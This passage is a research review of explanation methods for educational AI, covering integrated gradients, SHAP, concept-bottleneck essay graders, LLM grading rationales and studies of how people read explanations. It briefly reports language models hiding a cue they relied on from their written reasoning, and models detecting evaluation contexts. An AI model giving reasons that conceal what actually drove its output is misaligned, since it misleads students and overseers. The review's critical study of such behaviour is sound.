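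The researchers conclude that teachers trusted whatever fitted their prior beliefs. They may be right, but the evidence is thin, because the features the teachers had picked in advance matched their preferred explanation in only about 26 per cent of cases. The votes for the control are more informative. If people who teach the subject cannot tell that an explanation's signs have been reversed, their approval is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

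In the last part of the interview, the teachers saw which features changed most in importance between the two courses, and 18 of the 21 suggested at least one improvement to a course. For functional programming, 70 per cent proposed changing the curriculum, for example by reordering the material. For the other pair of courses, the most common idea was to redistribute the problems. Several teachers had noticed that the time students needed for a correct quiz answer mattered late in the course. They thought the quizzes became hard too abruptly and suggested easier questions to start with.

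Swamy and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanations are useful. However, nobody made the changes and measured their effect, and no comparison group received an arbitrary list of features. Experienced teachers could probably have thought of shorter videos and better-spaced exercises with an arbitrary list, or without any list. The teachers also struggled to interpret importance scores that had no sign. They wanted to know whether more time spent on videos helped students, but these scores don't show whether more of an important feature is better.

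### What students consider fair

The largest study of students' reactions used a readable model. Lünich and Keller (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Academic Performance Prediction*, showed 1,047 students in Germany one of four decision trees that predicted whether someone would drop out. The tree had either two levels or up to five, and a note below it gave its accuracy as either 65 or 95 per cent. The students then rated on five-point scales how understandable the reasons were and how fair the prediction was.

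Simpler trees scored slightly higher on both kinds of question (standardised effects of 0.16 and 0.12). Accuracy had no detectable effect on either, although the students rated the 95 per cent trees as more accurate. A 65 per cent tree would misclassify 35 students in 100, compared with 5 for a 95 per cent tree. Nothing was at stake for the participants, and students who had just received a wrong warning might have cared much more about accuracy. Still, a university that relied on such ratings could make its system look fairer by simplifying the diagram, and would not learn from them that errors had risen sevenfold.

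How well students felt they understood the tree was strongly related to how fair they found it. This link seemed somewhat weaker among students who trusted their university, though that result was at the edge of statistical significance. Lünich and Keller measured only the feeling of understanding and did not test whether students could work out a prediction from the tree.

Vinitra Swamy, who led the two EPFL studies, later considered explanations written for students in her thesis, *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025). It includes a system in which a language model turns an explainer's output into written feedback. In the middle of a semester, 114 university students judged how actionable they found such feedback. Their judgments are useful because feedback has to be usable to help, but students may also find incorrect advice actionable.

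The thesis also reports interviews with 20 learning scientists, who were much less tolerant of inconsistency in a model than in human teaching assistants. This matters because retraining the same network on the same data from different random starting weights could produce very different explanations. A student might hear one day that chapter 5 is the problem, and the next day that chapter 5 is excellent and the videos for chapter 3 need work.

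### Networks that select their own inputs

In *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations*, Swamy, Frej and Käser (2023) conclude from such results that education should give up post-hoc explanations. They want explanations that arrive within seconds, reflect what the network does, suggest an action, make sense to non-specialists and stay consistent across similar cases. In their view, current explainers fall short on all of these. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual searches can take tens of minutes, rarely include a measure of certainty, and may give different results with a different random seed. They propose deep networks whose structure supplies the explanation, an idea also applied in rubric-based essay graders. They prefer this to going back to decision trees because they expect deep networks to remain dominant.

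The thesis tests one such design, InterpretCC. One network selects a few of a student's features, and a second makes the prediction from those alone. In four online courses, the first network selected about 10 per cent of the 45 features. With data from only the first 40 per cent of each course, InterpretCC's balanced accuracy was 3 to 9 points higher than an ordinary network's in three courses and 1 point lower in the fourth. The results from these courses showed little sign of the expected trade-off between accuracy and readability.

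Swamy says this makes it possible to state, for example, that a student's regularity and video watching were the only aspects the model used. That is not quite true, because the first network uses every feature to make its selection, so a change in an unselected feature could alter the selection and with it the score. The second network is still a deep network, so a student who learns that it used "regularity" does not know whether studying at more regular hours would raise the prediction.

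Fifty-six teachers compared explanations from two versions of InterpretCC and two other interpretable designs. The version described here had the highest overall rating, 3.78 out of 5, and the others scored between 3.20 and 3.41. The teachers did not rate LIME, SHAP or integrated gradients, so the ratings are not evidence that teachers prefer interpretable designs to post-hoc explanations. The ratings also measure how convincing the explanations were, and the interviews with the deliberately wrong control give a reason not to rely on how convincing an explanation is.

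There is also a reasonable case for keeping post-hoc methods. They work on a network already in use, without retraining it or risking its accuracy, and an auditor usually has to examine the existing network. The complaint that they are slow does not apply to integrated gradients. Nor are the new designs' explanations clearly more accurate. In the thesis's tests on artificial data with known important features, integrated gradients correctly identified 92 per cent of the top five and InterpretCC 88 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error. SHAP identified 52 per cent. Training the networks on slightly altered student records as well as the originals made the explanations more consistent in some settings, with no loss of accuracy, so instability may be partly curable.

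Lu and colleagues trained a recurrent network on the marks of 244 students in a data structures course at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. From the fifth of 42 assessments onwards, they explain the prediction after each new mark with two post-hoc methods, DiCE and Gradient SHAP, a relative of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. If both methods identify the same assessments for a student at risk, the instructor starts with those. Otherwise the instructor chooses between using SHAP to diagnose what lowered the prediction and using DiCE to suggest what would change it.

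This division fits the hypothetical student above, who had one explanation of a low score and another of how to raise it. Lu and colleagues describe agreement as a reason for more confidence, not as evidence that an assessment causes success. Their records come from 2021 and 2022, so the students could not have acted on the explanations. To find out whether the procedure helps, an instructor would have to give some at-risk students the explanations and others only the prediction, then compare their final marks.

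## Explaining a machine-graded essay

A network that grades essays receives a string of words, not named features such as counts of videos and quizzes. The grade should reflect qualities such as clear organisation or good use of evidence, which can't be found in any single word. An explanation of the grade can refer to the words, refer to those qualities, or give reasons in sentences.

In an invented case, a fourteen-year-old argues in an essay that her town should keep its library open on Sundays. She writes that her grandmother reads there because her flat is cold. She also concedes, "However, staff cost money." A network gives the essay 3 out of 6. She expected a 4 and is thinking about an appeal.

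### Colouring the words

Most current text graders are transformers, the same type of network as language models. Software splits the essay into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Integrated gradients gives an attribution to every number in every embedding, and the software then adds up the attributions for each token.

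If each embedding had only two numbers and the baseline were all zeros, each number's attribution would be its value times its average gradient along the path from the baseline to the embedding.

| Token (invented figures) | Embedding | Average gradients | Products | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| However | (0.6, −0.2) | (1.0, 0.5) | 0.6 and −0.1 | +0.5 |
| cold | (0.8, 0.4) | (0.5, −1.0) | 0.4 and −0.4 | 0 |

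The network can respond to a word that appears without colour. "However" would appear in colour and "cold" would not, but only because the two halves of the embedding for "cold" contribute 0.4 points each in opposite directions and cancel out.

The baseline is harder to interpret than a black picture. Halfway along the path, every embedding is half its normal size and corresponds to no word. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that language models that write one word at a time are not trained to treat zeros, or the padding that fills up short texts, as missing information. The model in that paper is trained to fill in hidden words, so it has a token for missing information, which the paper uses as the baseline. A grading model without such a token has no equally natural baseline.

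If the grader is a general language model that someone has prompted to grade, explaining the grade also requires choosing which output to explain and which parts of the prompt to include. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) used integrated gradients with 50 steps to find which words made two language models classify a text as a test. It explained the difference between each model's scores for the two possible answers. For the library essay, this could be the difference between the scores for "3" and "4", which is close to what the girl wants to know. The paper also set the gradients for the instructions around the text to zero. A school could do the same with the rubric in its prompt, but the attributions for the essay would then no longer add up to the whole difference.

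There is also some evidence that integrated gradients "performs poorly for LLMs", as *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) concludes. In one of the paper's examples, the method gave too much influence to the beginning of the text and obscured "Columbia", the word that mattered most for the output. The paper's version of the method treats a list of numbers as a vector and takes its length, whereas the recipe above adds the numbers up, so the result may not carry over exactly.

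As with the hours of practice, a correct attribution does not show what to change, and adding a second "However" might not add half a point. Word maps are also limited because they can only colour words that are in the essay. If the girl lost a point because she gave no figures on how many people use the library, a map of her words cannot show this.

### What word attributions revealed about graders

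The most detailed studies that apply integrated gradients to essay graders are several years old. *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) examined three graders trained on a public collection of essays by high school students. One used BERT, an early transformer. Most of its attribution went to two markers that software adds to every text, and the words with high attributions included "the", "to" and "and".

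A student would learn nothing from such a map, although the calculation could be correct. The markers are the same in every essay, but the baseline replaced them with zeros as well. If a developer kept the markers in the baseline, they would get zero attribution, as a black pixel does when the baseline is a black picture.

Singla and colleagues used zeros because an empty essay should score zero, and they describe the attributions as adding up to the essay's score. That holds only if the network outputs 0 for the zeros. If the girl's grader outputs 1.2 for them, the attributions for her words add up to 1.8, not to her score of 3.

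The attributions were more useful for testing the graders. When Singla and colleagues deleted the quarter of the words with the lowest attributions, the BERT grader kept at least 95 per cent of its original agreement with human marks. An earlier study of the two other graders, *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism* (Parekh, Singla and colleagues, 2020), found that about 31 per cent of an essay's words were enough for one grader to come within a point of its original score, and about 51 per cent for the other. The shortened essays were ungrammatical. Adding false statements, such as that the world is flat, raised scores.

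The collection includes both a 30-point scale and a scale from 0 to 3, and a one-point margin is much larger on the second. The graders are also far behind current models. But the test does not depend on the type of grader, and readers do not have to trust the colours, because the evidence is the shortened essay's new score.

Single words may be the wrong unit for an explanation. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that lets people group words, then calculates SHAP values by removing whole groups. The girl could treat "because her flat is cold" as one reason. The tool also plots how the output changes as it removes the groups, so that users can check their explanation. Of the ten people who tried it, the four without machine-learning experience rated its ease of use at 3.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.0 for the other six. Those four still gave it 6.3 for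 helping them understand the model, but the study did not test whether they understood it better.

### Explaining the whole grader

Other explanations describe an essay by measurable properties, such as sentence length or variety of vocabulary. Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, used 61 such properties to study six transformer graders they had built for research. The graders covered three writing tasks for American pupils in grades 6 and 8, with about 12,700 responses each. For every task, one grader scored Expression and another scored Conventions, which covers grammar and mechanics.

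Hemenway and Wolfe trained a random forest, an average of many decision trees, to predict each grader's scores from the 61 features. Before interpreting any feature, they tested the forest on responses it had not been trained on, and it accounted for 81 to 95 per cent of the variation in the grader's scores. A simpler model based on six groups of features accounted for only 33 to 57 per cent, so an explanation using those groups would have missed much of what the grader did.

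They then calculated SHAP values for the forest. Of the 20 most important features for Expression, 75 to 90 per cent were also among the top 20 for Conventions. Two marks that look like separate judgements on a school report may therefore depend largely on the same properties of the text, weighted differently.

Features that matched the official rubric made up 90 to 95 per cent of the importance of the top 15 features for Expression, but only 12 to 18 per cent for Conventions. A single researcher decided which features matched. Some of the combined features had been designed with the rubric in mind, which tends to raise the percentages, while the crude measures of grammar tend to lower them. Hemenway and Wolfe stress that the percentages depend on these choices, so it is too early to conclude that the Conventions graders ignored the rubric. The results give an auditor reason to look more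 closely at Conventions, but the girl cannot infer from them why her own essay got a 3.

### A grade made from eight scores

A teacher who disputes a grade usually argues about the rubric: the thesis is clearer than that, or the evidence is weaker. Chaudhary, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *EssayCBM*, built a grader around this kind of discussion. It is a concept bottleneck model, which means that all information about the essay has to pass through a few named concepts before it can affect the grade:

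essay → eight concept scores → grade

The system scores an essay on eight concepts: thesis clarity, evidence use, organisation and coherence, grammar, vocabulary, sentence variety, critical thinking and fluency. A language network turns the essay into a list of numbers, eight small classifiers turn that list into the concept scores, and a final function computes the grade from those scores alone. Because the concepts are part of the calculation, this is not a post-hoc explanation.

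Chaudhary and colleagues tested the design with four networks and compared each version with an ordinary grader built on the same network. Macro-F1 measures accuracy in a way that gives rare grades as much weight as common ones.

| Network | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: EssayCBM | Macro-F1: ordinary | Macro-F1: EssayCBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 80.70% | 81.14% | 60.01% | 62.38% |
| RoBERTa | 80.70% | 79.39% | 61.98% | 58.88% |
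| GPT-2 | 78.07% | 79.03% | 57.81% | 56.21% |
| LSTM | 79.39% | 80.19% | 44.25% | 44.21% |

Accuracy rose slightly for three networks and fell for one, while macro-F1 fell for three and rose for one. Several of the percentages fit a test set of 228 essays, and if that was its size, BERT's gain in accuracy is a single essay. The bottleneck seems to do little harm, but the table is no evidence that it improves grading. Both designs misgrade about one essay in five, and their much lower macro-F1 indicates that they do worst on the rarer grades.

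A teacher can change any concept score, and the system recomputes the grade without processing the essay again. Suppose, for simplicity, that the grade is the rounded average of eight scores from 1 to 6. The girl has 4 for thesis clarity, organisation, grammar and fluency, 3 for vocabulary, sentence variety and critical thinking, and 2 for evidence use. The average is 3.375, so her grade is 3. If her teacher decides that the grandmother's cold flat and the cost of staff deserve a 4 for evidence, the average rises to 3.625 and the grade to 4. A teacher can't correct the grade this way with a word map, because changing the colour of a word has no effect on the score.

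The 2 for evidence still comes from an opaque network, so someone who wanted to know which sentences led to it would again need an attribution method. The network also learned from scores generated by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, rather than by teachers. Chaudhary and colleagues say only that they verified these labels for consistency, and they leave the question of whether teachers would agree with the predicted scores to future work. They also trained the network to predict the concept scores and the final grade at the same time, so it may have learned to shift a concept score because that made the predicted grade more accurate, and not because the essay's evidence was poor.

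A cheaper alternative is to ask a general language model for a grade on each criterion. The output looks the same, but the model may not represent the criteria separately. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, studied this in 25 open language models, using answers from an English test for college students in Taiwan. They had another model spoil 26 good answers, one criterion at a time, and two trained raters confirmed which criterion had been made worse. For each criterion, they averaged the difference in activations between the good and spoiled versions to get a direction, much like a concept vector.

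For the longer tasks, these directions were partly distinct. Huang and colleagues then added them to the activations while the models graded the spoiled answers. For answers with spoiled grammar, adding the grammar direction raised the score, but adding the directions for other criteria raised it almost as much. On average, the matching direction raised the score by 0.007 points more than the others did, about 2 per cent of its effect.

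This does not prove that the models have only one general sense of quality, because a grader that averaged separate marks might respond similarly. Better vocabulary lifts an average as much as better grammar does, unless the vocabulary mark is already at its maximum. Averaging is a harder way to explain a second result, which is that when the researchers removed the part that all the directions had in common, what was left no longer raised the scores. Human raters also let an overall impression influence their separate marks, so the models may have learned this from people. None of the 25 models was trained to follow instructions, and their grades agreed only modestly with human ones (median correlation 0.41), so commercial graders may behave differently. A school that buys one could ask the supplier to repeat the test.

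### Reasons in sentences

A language model can also return a written reason with the grade, such as "The essay does not consider opposing views." This is the easiest explanation to read. The girl can see at once that it is wrong about her essay, because she included the objection that staff cost money. But even if it had described her essay accurately, it might not have been the reason for the 3.

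*Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both already ageing at the time, wrote rationales close in meaning to those of human raters. The paper supports automated scoring where both the scores and the rationales closely match those of human raters. However, this similarity is only evidence that the rationales are plausible, since a model could learn to write like a rater while grading by length. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites experiments on other tasks in which language models used a hidden cue to reach an answer but left it out of their written reasoning. Newer models built for step-by-step reasoning also seldom disclosed such cues.

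In *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*, a student workshop paper at the annual conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026) analysed 400 gradings by ten expert human tutors, covering 100 stories by secondary school students. In each grading, the tutor marked the story on ten criteria for a total out of 40, wrote comments, and linked passages to the criteria as evidence. Talsania and colleagues stored all this as a network, reconstructed a score from the criteria for which the tutor had cited evidence, and then removed items from the network to see how the reconstructed score changed.

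Removing a central criterion (description, theme depth or characters) lowered the reconstructed score by about 25 per cent on average, while removing the opening, the ending or the plot lowered it by less than 1 per cent. Removing cited passages made hardly any difference. Talsania and colleagues infer that the rubric is central to scoring, whereas the passages may mainly be justifications that tutors add afterwards.

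The inference is plausible, but their formula produces much of this contrast by itself. If a tutor gives 3 out of 4 for characters and cites four passages, the formula counts the mark of 3/4 once for each passage and averages these to get 0.75. The average stays at 0.75 as passages are removed and drops to zero only when none are left, whereas removing a criterion always removes its term from the sum. The researchers had also picked the central criteria because removing them had the largest effect in an earlier step. And since the total is defined as the sum of the ten marks, the marks must account for it, even if a tutor first settled on 29 out of 40 and then distributed the points to fit. Talsania and colleagues caution that the experiments keep the tutors' scores fixed and do not identify what caused them.

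Anyone with access to a machine grader can delete the passage an explanation cites and have the rest graded afresh, which is impossible with a tutor. *From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) did this with transcripts of mathematics lessons, which models scored from 1 to 7 for the quality of the teacher's feedback. The study used SHAP to identify the ten most influential sentences for eight models trained on this task. Nine general language models picked their own ten. The two sets shared only one or two sentences.

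Bueno and colleagues then deleted the chosen sentences one at a time and concluded that SHAP's choices were more faithful. Their figures give only limited support for this. When they deleted the sentences chosen for each model, scores changed by an average of 0.018 points per sentence for the trained models, using SHAP's choices, and 0.017 for the language models, using their own. SHAP did much better when the researchers tested the language models' choices on the trained models, but it had an advantage because its choices had been calculated for those models. Deleting SHAP's top sentence also often changed the language models' scores sharply, which is fairer evidence in its favour.

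The scoring was also poor. The best trained model was off by 0.96 points on average, exactly as much as if it had given every lesson the same middling score. We may not learn much about a good model from explanations of this one. Still, a student who received both kinds of explanation would see mostly different sentences in each, and would need a rerun to find out which ones mattered.

### Liking a grader and challenging it

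Orgill, Rice and colleagues (2026) tested whether students accept machine grading more readily when they know more about it. Their randomised trial, reported in *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders*, involved 155 students in an introductory computing course at an American university. The students described in plain English what short pieces of code do, and a grader based on GPT-4 marked the answers and gave written feedback.

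The 81 students in the treatment group first read a statement and answered questions about it. They learned that the developers had used real student answers, that the grader was about as accurate as human graders, and that it graded overall meaning rather than key words. Each exercise also showed the grader's accuracy in earlier tests and the number of answers in those tests. The 74 students in the control group learned only that an AI was grading them.

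Afterwards, both groups rated statements from −2 (disagree) to 2 (agree).

| Statement, shortened | Treatment | Control | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grading was accurate | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| The feedback was helpful | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| I like this grader | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| I would like it to grade my exams | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The treatment group thought the grader more accurate, but did not like it more and was no keener to have it grade exams. The survey compared the groups on nine statements, so one difference at this significance level could easily arise by chance. If the effect is real, it may only show that people tend to repeat a claim of accuracy they have just read. In both groups, about a quarter of the comments on negative experiences complained of strictness, including one about losing marks for a single missing word.

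"Transparency" in this trial meant general facts about the grader. Neither group learned how the grader had reached a particular mark, so the results cannot show whether such explanations help. The survey also did not measure whether students could recognise a wrong mark or get it corrected. The statement said that the grader was occasionally wrong and advised students to reword rejected answers, which could get an answer accepted but would not challenge the original decision.

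Orgill and colleagues suggest that the students may have been relaxed about machine grading because they could already appeal to course staff. If so, being able to object may matter more for students' acceptance than information about the grader's accuracy. However, whether students like a grader doesn't establish whether they can successfully contest its marks.

### What the girl could write in her appeal

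A word map gives a student the weakest evidence for raising her grade from a 3 to a 4. "The network gave 'However' +0.5" is not an argument for a higher grade, and an examiner could not check it by reading the essay. But a map can suggest an experiment. If the second half of her essay has no colour, she could ask the school to grade the first half alone. If the shortened essay also gets a 3, she can write, "The grade stays the same when my last three paragraphs are missing." A teacher can verify this fact about the grader without any knowledge of gradients.

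A concept bottleneck lets a student make a specific claim: "The system gave me 2 for evidence use, but paragraphs two and four each contain a reason with an example. Please review that score and recompute the grade." The teacher can judge this against the rubric, and both can see how a correction changes the grade. If all eight scores are fair but the student objects to how the system combines them, she has to persuade whoever chose the formula instead.

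A written reason is the easiest to quote. "The explanation says that I ignored opposing views, but I discussed the cost of staff" is a strong objection because it shows that the school gave her a false reason, whether or not that reason reflects what the network did. Disproving the reason does not show that the essay deserves a 4, since the low grade may have had another cause. She should therefore ask for a new grade as well as a new reason, preferably from a teacher who has seen neither the 3 nor the machine's comments. The new grade will depend somewhat on the teacher. Among the tutors whom Talsania and colleagues studied, the tutor's identity accounted for 6.8 per cent of the variation in scores.

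## Whether lay people can predict a model from its heatmaps

A student can use an explanation in an appeal only if she understands it, and asking her whether she does is a poor test. Researchers often use forward simulation, in which people try to predict the model's output with the help of its explanations. A prediction is correct if it matches the model's output, even when that output is wrong. For example, the girl's parents could look at the records and attributions of twenty other pupils and predict which families the school's software would write to. If they did no better than chance, they probably would not have learned how the software works. Neither the caption experiment nor the trial with eye doctors asked people to predict a network's output.

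### What image studies left open

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested six heatmap methods, including integrated gradients, with 1,150 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. One group studied the images without maps. Others studied them with heatmaps, and a control group saw maps that marked eye-catching regions independently of the network. Nobody saw heatmaps during the test, because a map might reveal the answer.

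How much heatmaps helped depended on the task. One network separated huskies from wolves by the background. In the last round, participants without heatmaps correctly predicted 63 per cent of its answers, those who had studied integrated gradients 73 per cent, and those who had studied Grad-CAM 84 per cent. Over all three rounds, only Grad-CAM and two other methods were significantly better than no heatmap. Integrated gradients did help significantly with a network that sorted leaves into two plant families (85 per cent against 79 without heatmaps in the last round). No method helped with a network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Colin and colleagues suspect that a heatmap can show people where to look, such as at a fox's ear, but not which feature of the ear matters.

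They also measured each method's faithfulness by deleting the pixels it ranked highest and recording how far the network's score fell. More faithful methods were no more useful to people, and perhaps slightly less useful. The methods also differ in how cluttered their maps look, so this result doesn't show that faithfulness is unimportant.

People can also make sense of pictures without help, as their score of 79 per cent on leaves without heatmaps shows. Colin and colleagues limited this advantage by choosing photographs of dogs and foxes so that the network got half of them wrong, which meant that recognising the animal was not enough to predict the network's answer. But a viewer who recognises snow can still work out what a badly placed heatmap should have marked.

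### Charts with nothing to recognise

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used meaningless line charts. They recruited 200 people in Britain and the United States through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and 134 reported no technical background.

Each chart was a randomly wandering line of 200 points, to which software had added either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) spanning 30 points. The line had other ups and downs of similar size, so it was hard to tell by eye which one determined the class. A heatmap marked the place without indicating whether it was a peak or a valley. Participants had to work out the rule from the line under the colour, so Baer and colleagues could leave the heatmaps visible during the test without giving away the answers.

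The "AI's" classes and heatmaps in this study both came from the known rule rather than a trained network, so the researchers could set exactly how faithful the heatmaps were. For one group, the highlighted region matched the peak or valley completely. For the other three groups, they shifted it sideways until it covered 85, 70 or 55 per cent. The heatmaps otherwise looked alike. Participants practised on 20 charts, learning the AI's answer after each, and then predicted 20 more without feedback. Guessing would get 50 per cent right. The intervals for the means in the table are calculated from the standard deviations in the study.

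| Overlap with the true region | Participants | Mean accuracy (95% interval) | Difference from full overlap, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% (62–76) | – |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% (57–68) | −6.6 (−14.8 to 1.7) |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% (51–58) | −14.6 (−22.2 to −7.0) |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% (49–56) | −16.5 (−24.0 to −9.0) |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70 per cent overlap than at 100. The comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive, as the data are compatible with either no loss or a loss of 15 points. Accuracy hardly fell further between 70 and 55 per cent, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a drop of 10 points or more. They interpret this as a threshold between 100 and 70 per cent overlap. However, scores at 70 per cent were already close to guessing and had little room to fall, so a steady decline that stopped at 50 per cent accuracy would look much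 the same.

The averages also hide large differences between participants. With perfect heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 charts correctly, while many of the others stayed near chance. At 70 and 55 per cent overlap, nobody predicted more than 15 correctly. Less faithful heatmaps seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out the rule, rather than making everyone's predictions slightly worse.

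The misplaced highlights may have hurt performance mainly during practice. At 70 per cent overlap the highlight is only nine points out of place, so someone who already knew the rule could probably still have applied it. But a highlight that includes a stretch of ordinary line makes many wrong rules seem possible to someone still looking for the right one. This is a guess, because the study had no group that learned the rule in advance and none that worked without heatmaps. It is also unclear how closely integrated gradients would overlap the true region in a real network, because that region is unknown.

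### Right predictions, wrong rules

After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. Fourteen answers from the group with perfect heatmaps and 17 from the group with 85 per cent overlap mentioned peaks or valleys, compared with only 4 and 2 from the other two groups. Of the 23 participants with perfect heatmaps who predicted accurately, 12 named the right pattern, 9 named a wrong one and 2 reported no pattern.

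Anyone who surveys users has to decide whether it matters that they can predict the model or that they can state its rule. An interviewer who asked only for the rule would have concluded that almost half of the accurate predictors had learned nothing. Several of the accurate predictors would also explain the AI wrongly to others, which a count of correct predictions would not show. For example, a parent might correctly predict which families receive a letter and still tell the school authority that the model goes by neighbourhood. Some participants may simply have struggled to find words for a pattern in an unlabelled line. Across the four groups, 23 people described only the colours, writing for instance that the AI "focused on the hot areas".

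Participants' ratings of their own understanding were even less informative. In the group with perfect heatmaps, 59 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. This fell to 40 per cent in the group with 70 per cent overlap and 37 per cent in the group with 55 per cent overlap, although both groups predicted barely better than chance. Ratings of the explanations correlated with accuracy in the group with perfect heatmaps (0.28 to 0.43 for the five questions), but the correlations in the other groups were mostly close to zero.

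Chance explains only part of this contrast. In the two lowest groups, scores varied little more than the results of 20 coin tosses would, which left little for the ratings to predict. But scores in the group with 85 per cent overlap varied widely, and most ratings were still unrelated to them. A school that asks parents whether its explanations are clear therefore learns little about parents' understanding unless it already knows that the explanations are faithful. It could add a few prediction questions to the survey.

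### How people reason with attributions

In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied how people use attributions by asking 20 undergraduates to think aloud while predicting a model's output from five features, such as the acidity and alcohol content of a wine. Depending on the session, the students saw no explanation, attributions with a direction, or importance scores without one.

Everyone who saw attributions with a direction added them up, usually by comparing the longest bars. This works well but requires almost no understanding of the model, so a forward simulation test that displays such attributions partly tests whether people can add. With a complete method such as SHAP, the girl's parents in the earlier example could add 40 points for absences and 20 for homework to the typical pupil's 20 to get her score of 80. They would still not know what the model would predict for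 a pupil with half her absences.

Students reasoned in more varied ways when given importance scores without a direction. Some guessed each feature's direction from earlier cases and then added up the scores. Others looked at the two or three most important features and tried to remember a case with similar values. A few looked for patterns in the scores alone, such as whether acidity was more important than alcohol. Some gave up on the explanation and watched the same few features every time.

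Bin Rawshan and colleagues then tested 335 Prolific participants on three data sets and used software to infer which strategy best matched each person's answers. When participants saw importance scores, 37 to 39 per cent added them up, which was the most accurate strategy. Another 18 to 37 per cent focused on the most important features, and 22 to 35 per cent ignored the explanation. These percentages exclude the 14 per cent of participants who seemed to answer at random. The software could match answers only to strategies that the 20 students had described.

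Without the explanations, people who had practised with them generally still predicted better than people who had never seen any, so they had learned more than how to add up the attributions. But only 32 to 65 per cent of those who had practised with directed attributions still estimated and added them from memory, and the rest went back to relying on a few features.

Parents who want a different result need to know what would change the score, which is harder to work out. In a companion study, *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 24 undergraduates and then 340 other participants saw either a weight for each feature or a decision tree that approximated a network. They were better at predicting the network's answer than at finding a change to one feature that would reverse it.

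One student calculated that a mushroom's total was 290 above the threshold and that each unit of height counted for 90, so he had to reduce the height by "3 point something". Others changed the feature with the largest weight until the change felt big enough, or repeated a change from an earlier case. Repeating an earlier change was the least effective strategy. Weights helped most with wine, where the features had roughly linear effects, while decision trees helped most with mushrooms, where the effects were nonlinear.

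An explanation can also mislead because it is easy to read. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested whether 200 online participants recognised what an explanation leaves out. They used logistic regressions and decision trees, so unfaithful explanations could not have caused any mistakes. Participants judged one statement that the explanation supported and one that it gave no information about. Lists of feature importance were among the easiest explanations to understand and among those that participants most often read too much into. Participants who read too much into an explanation were more confident than those who noticed that the information was missing. The mother who takes "practice: +0.64" as advice to practise more makes this kind of mistake.

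### Text, charts and changes of mind

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, compared ways of presenting attributions. Their 283 Prolific participants, 108 of them students, predicted whether real Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 cases, participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion, then made a final choice. One group saw suggestions without explanations. The other groups also saw attributions, shown as colours in the student's data table, a bar chart or text.

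Participants were right 65.5 per cent of the time before the AI's suggestion and 72.3 per cent after it. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases (73 per cent), so participants would have done about as well by accepting every suggestion.

When the AI disagreed with participants' first choice, they switched in 48 per cent of cases if it was right and 34 per cent if it was wrong. Text and bar charts made people more likely to switch, while coloured tables had no clear effect. Among participants without AI experience, those who read text switched in 77 per cent of cases when the AI was right and 73 per cent when it was wrong. The text persuaded them without helping them recognise bad suggestions. Participants with AI experience distinguished better between good and bad suggestions, switching in 51 per cent of cases when the AI was right and 37 per cent when it was wrong.

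The comparison with coloured tables is not entirely fair. Spillner and colleagues fixed the suggestions for the coloured-table group in advance and worked backwards to calculate matching explanations, whereas the text and bar charts showed SHAP explanations of a real model.

Many people hardly read the explanations. In one case, the explanation contained an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87 per cent of those who had passed an ordinary attention check missed it. They had little reason to read closely, because the AI agreed with the choice they had already made. Participants generally spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them. The result may not apply to a family that receives an unexpected warning from a school, because they have more reason to read carefully than someone paid to judge strangers. It could well apply to a teacher checking a long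 list of mostly unsurprising predictions.

### Working alone and in groups

People who receive a decision can also discuss it with others. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Better Together?* with 43 people without technical knowledge of AI, using the Austrian employment score described earlier. Twelve worked alone and 31 in eight groups. They could consult 36 printed sheets that answered questions about the system's data, calculations, use and purpose. Then they answered four questions about Harald, an invented job-seeker, such as which level of employment chances the system would give him and whether he could appeal.

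People who worked alone answered an average of 3.2 of the four questions correctly, and group members 2.2. Several of those who worked alone calculated Harald's score exactly, which no group did. But they had 40 minutes for reading and answering instead of 30, and 11 of the 12 had a university degree, compared with about half of the group members. The difference is therefore weak evidence that groups understand less. One group of job trainers and their colleagues, who knew and trusted each other, answered all four questions correctly.

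Discussion was more useful for judging the system. One group compared two invented job-seekers, a woman with a degree in the IT sector and a man with compulsory schooling who worked as a cleaner. The system gave her a 30 per cent chance of employment and him 52 per cent. A participant noticed that the woman also lost points for the district she lived in, and the group later used the example in deciding whether the agency should adopt the system. People who worked alone often said they missed this kind of discussion.

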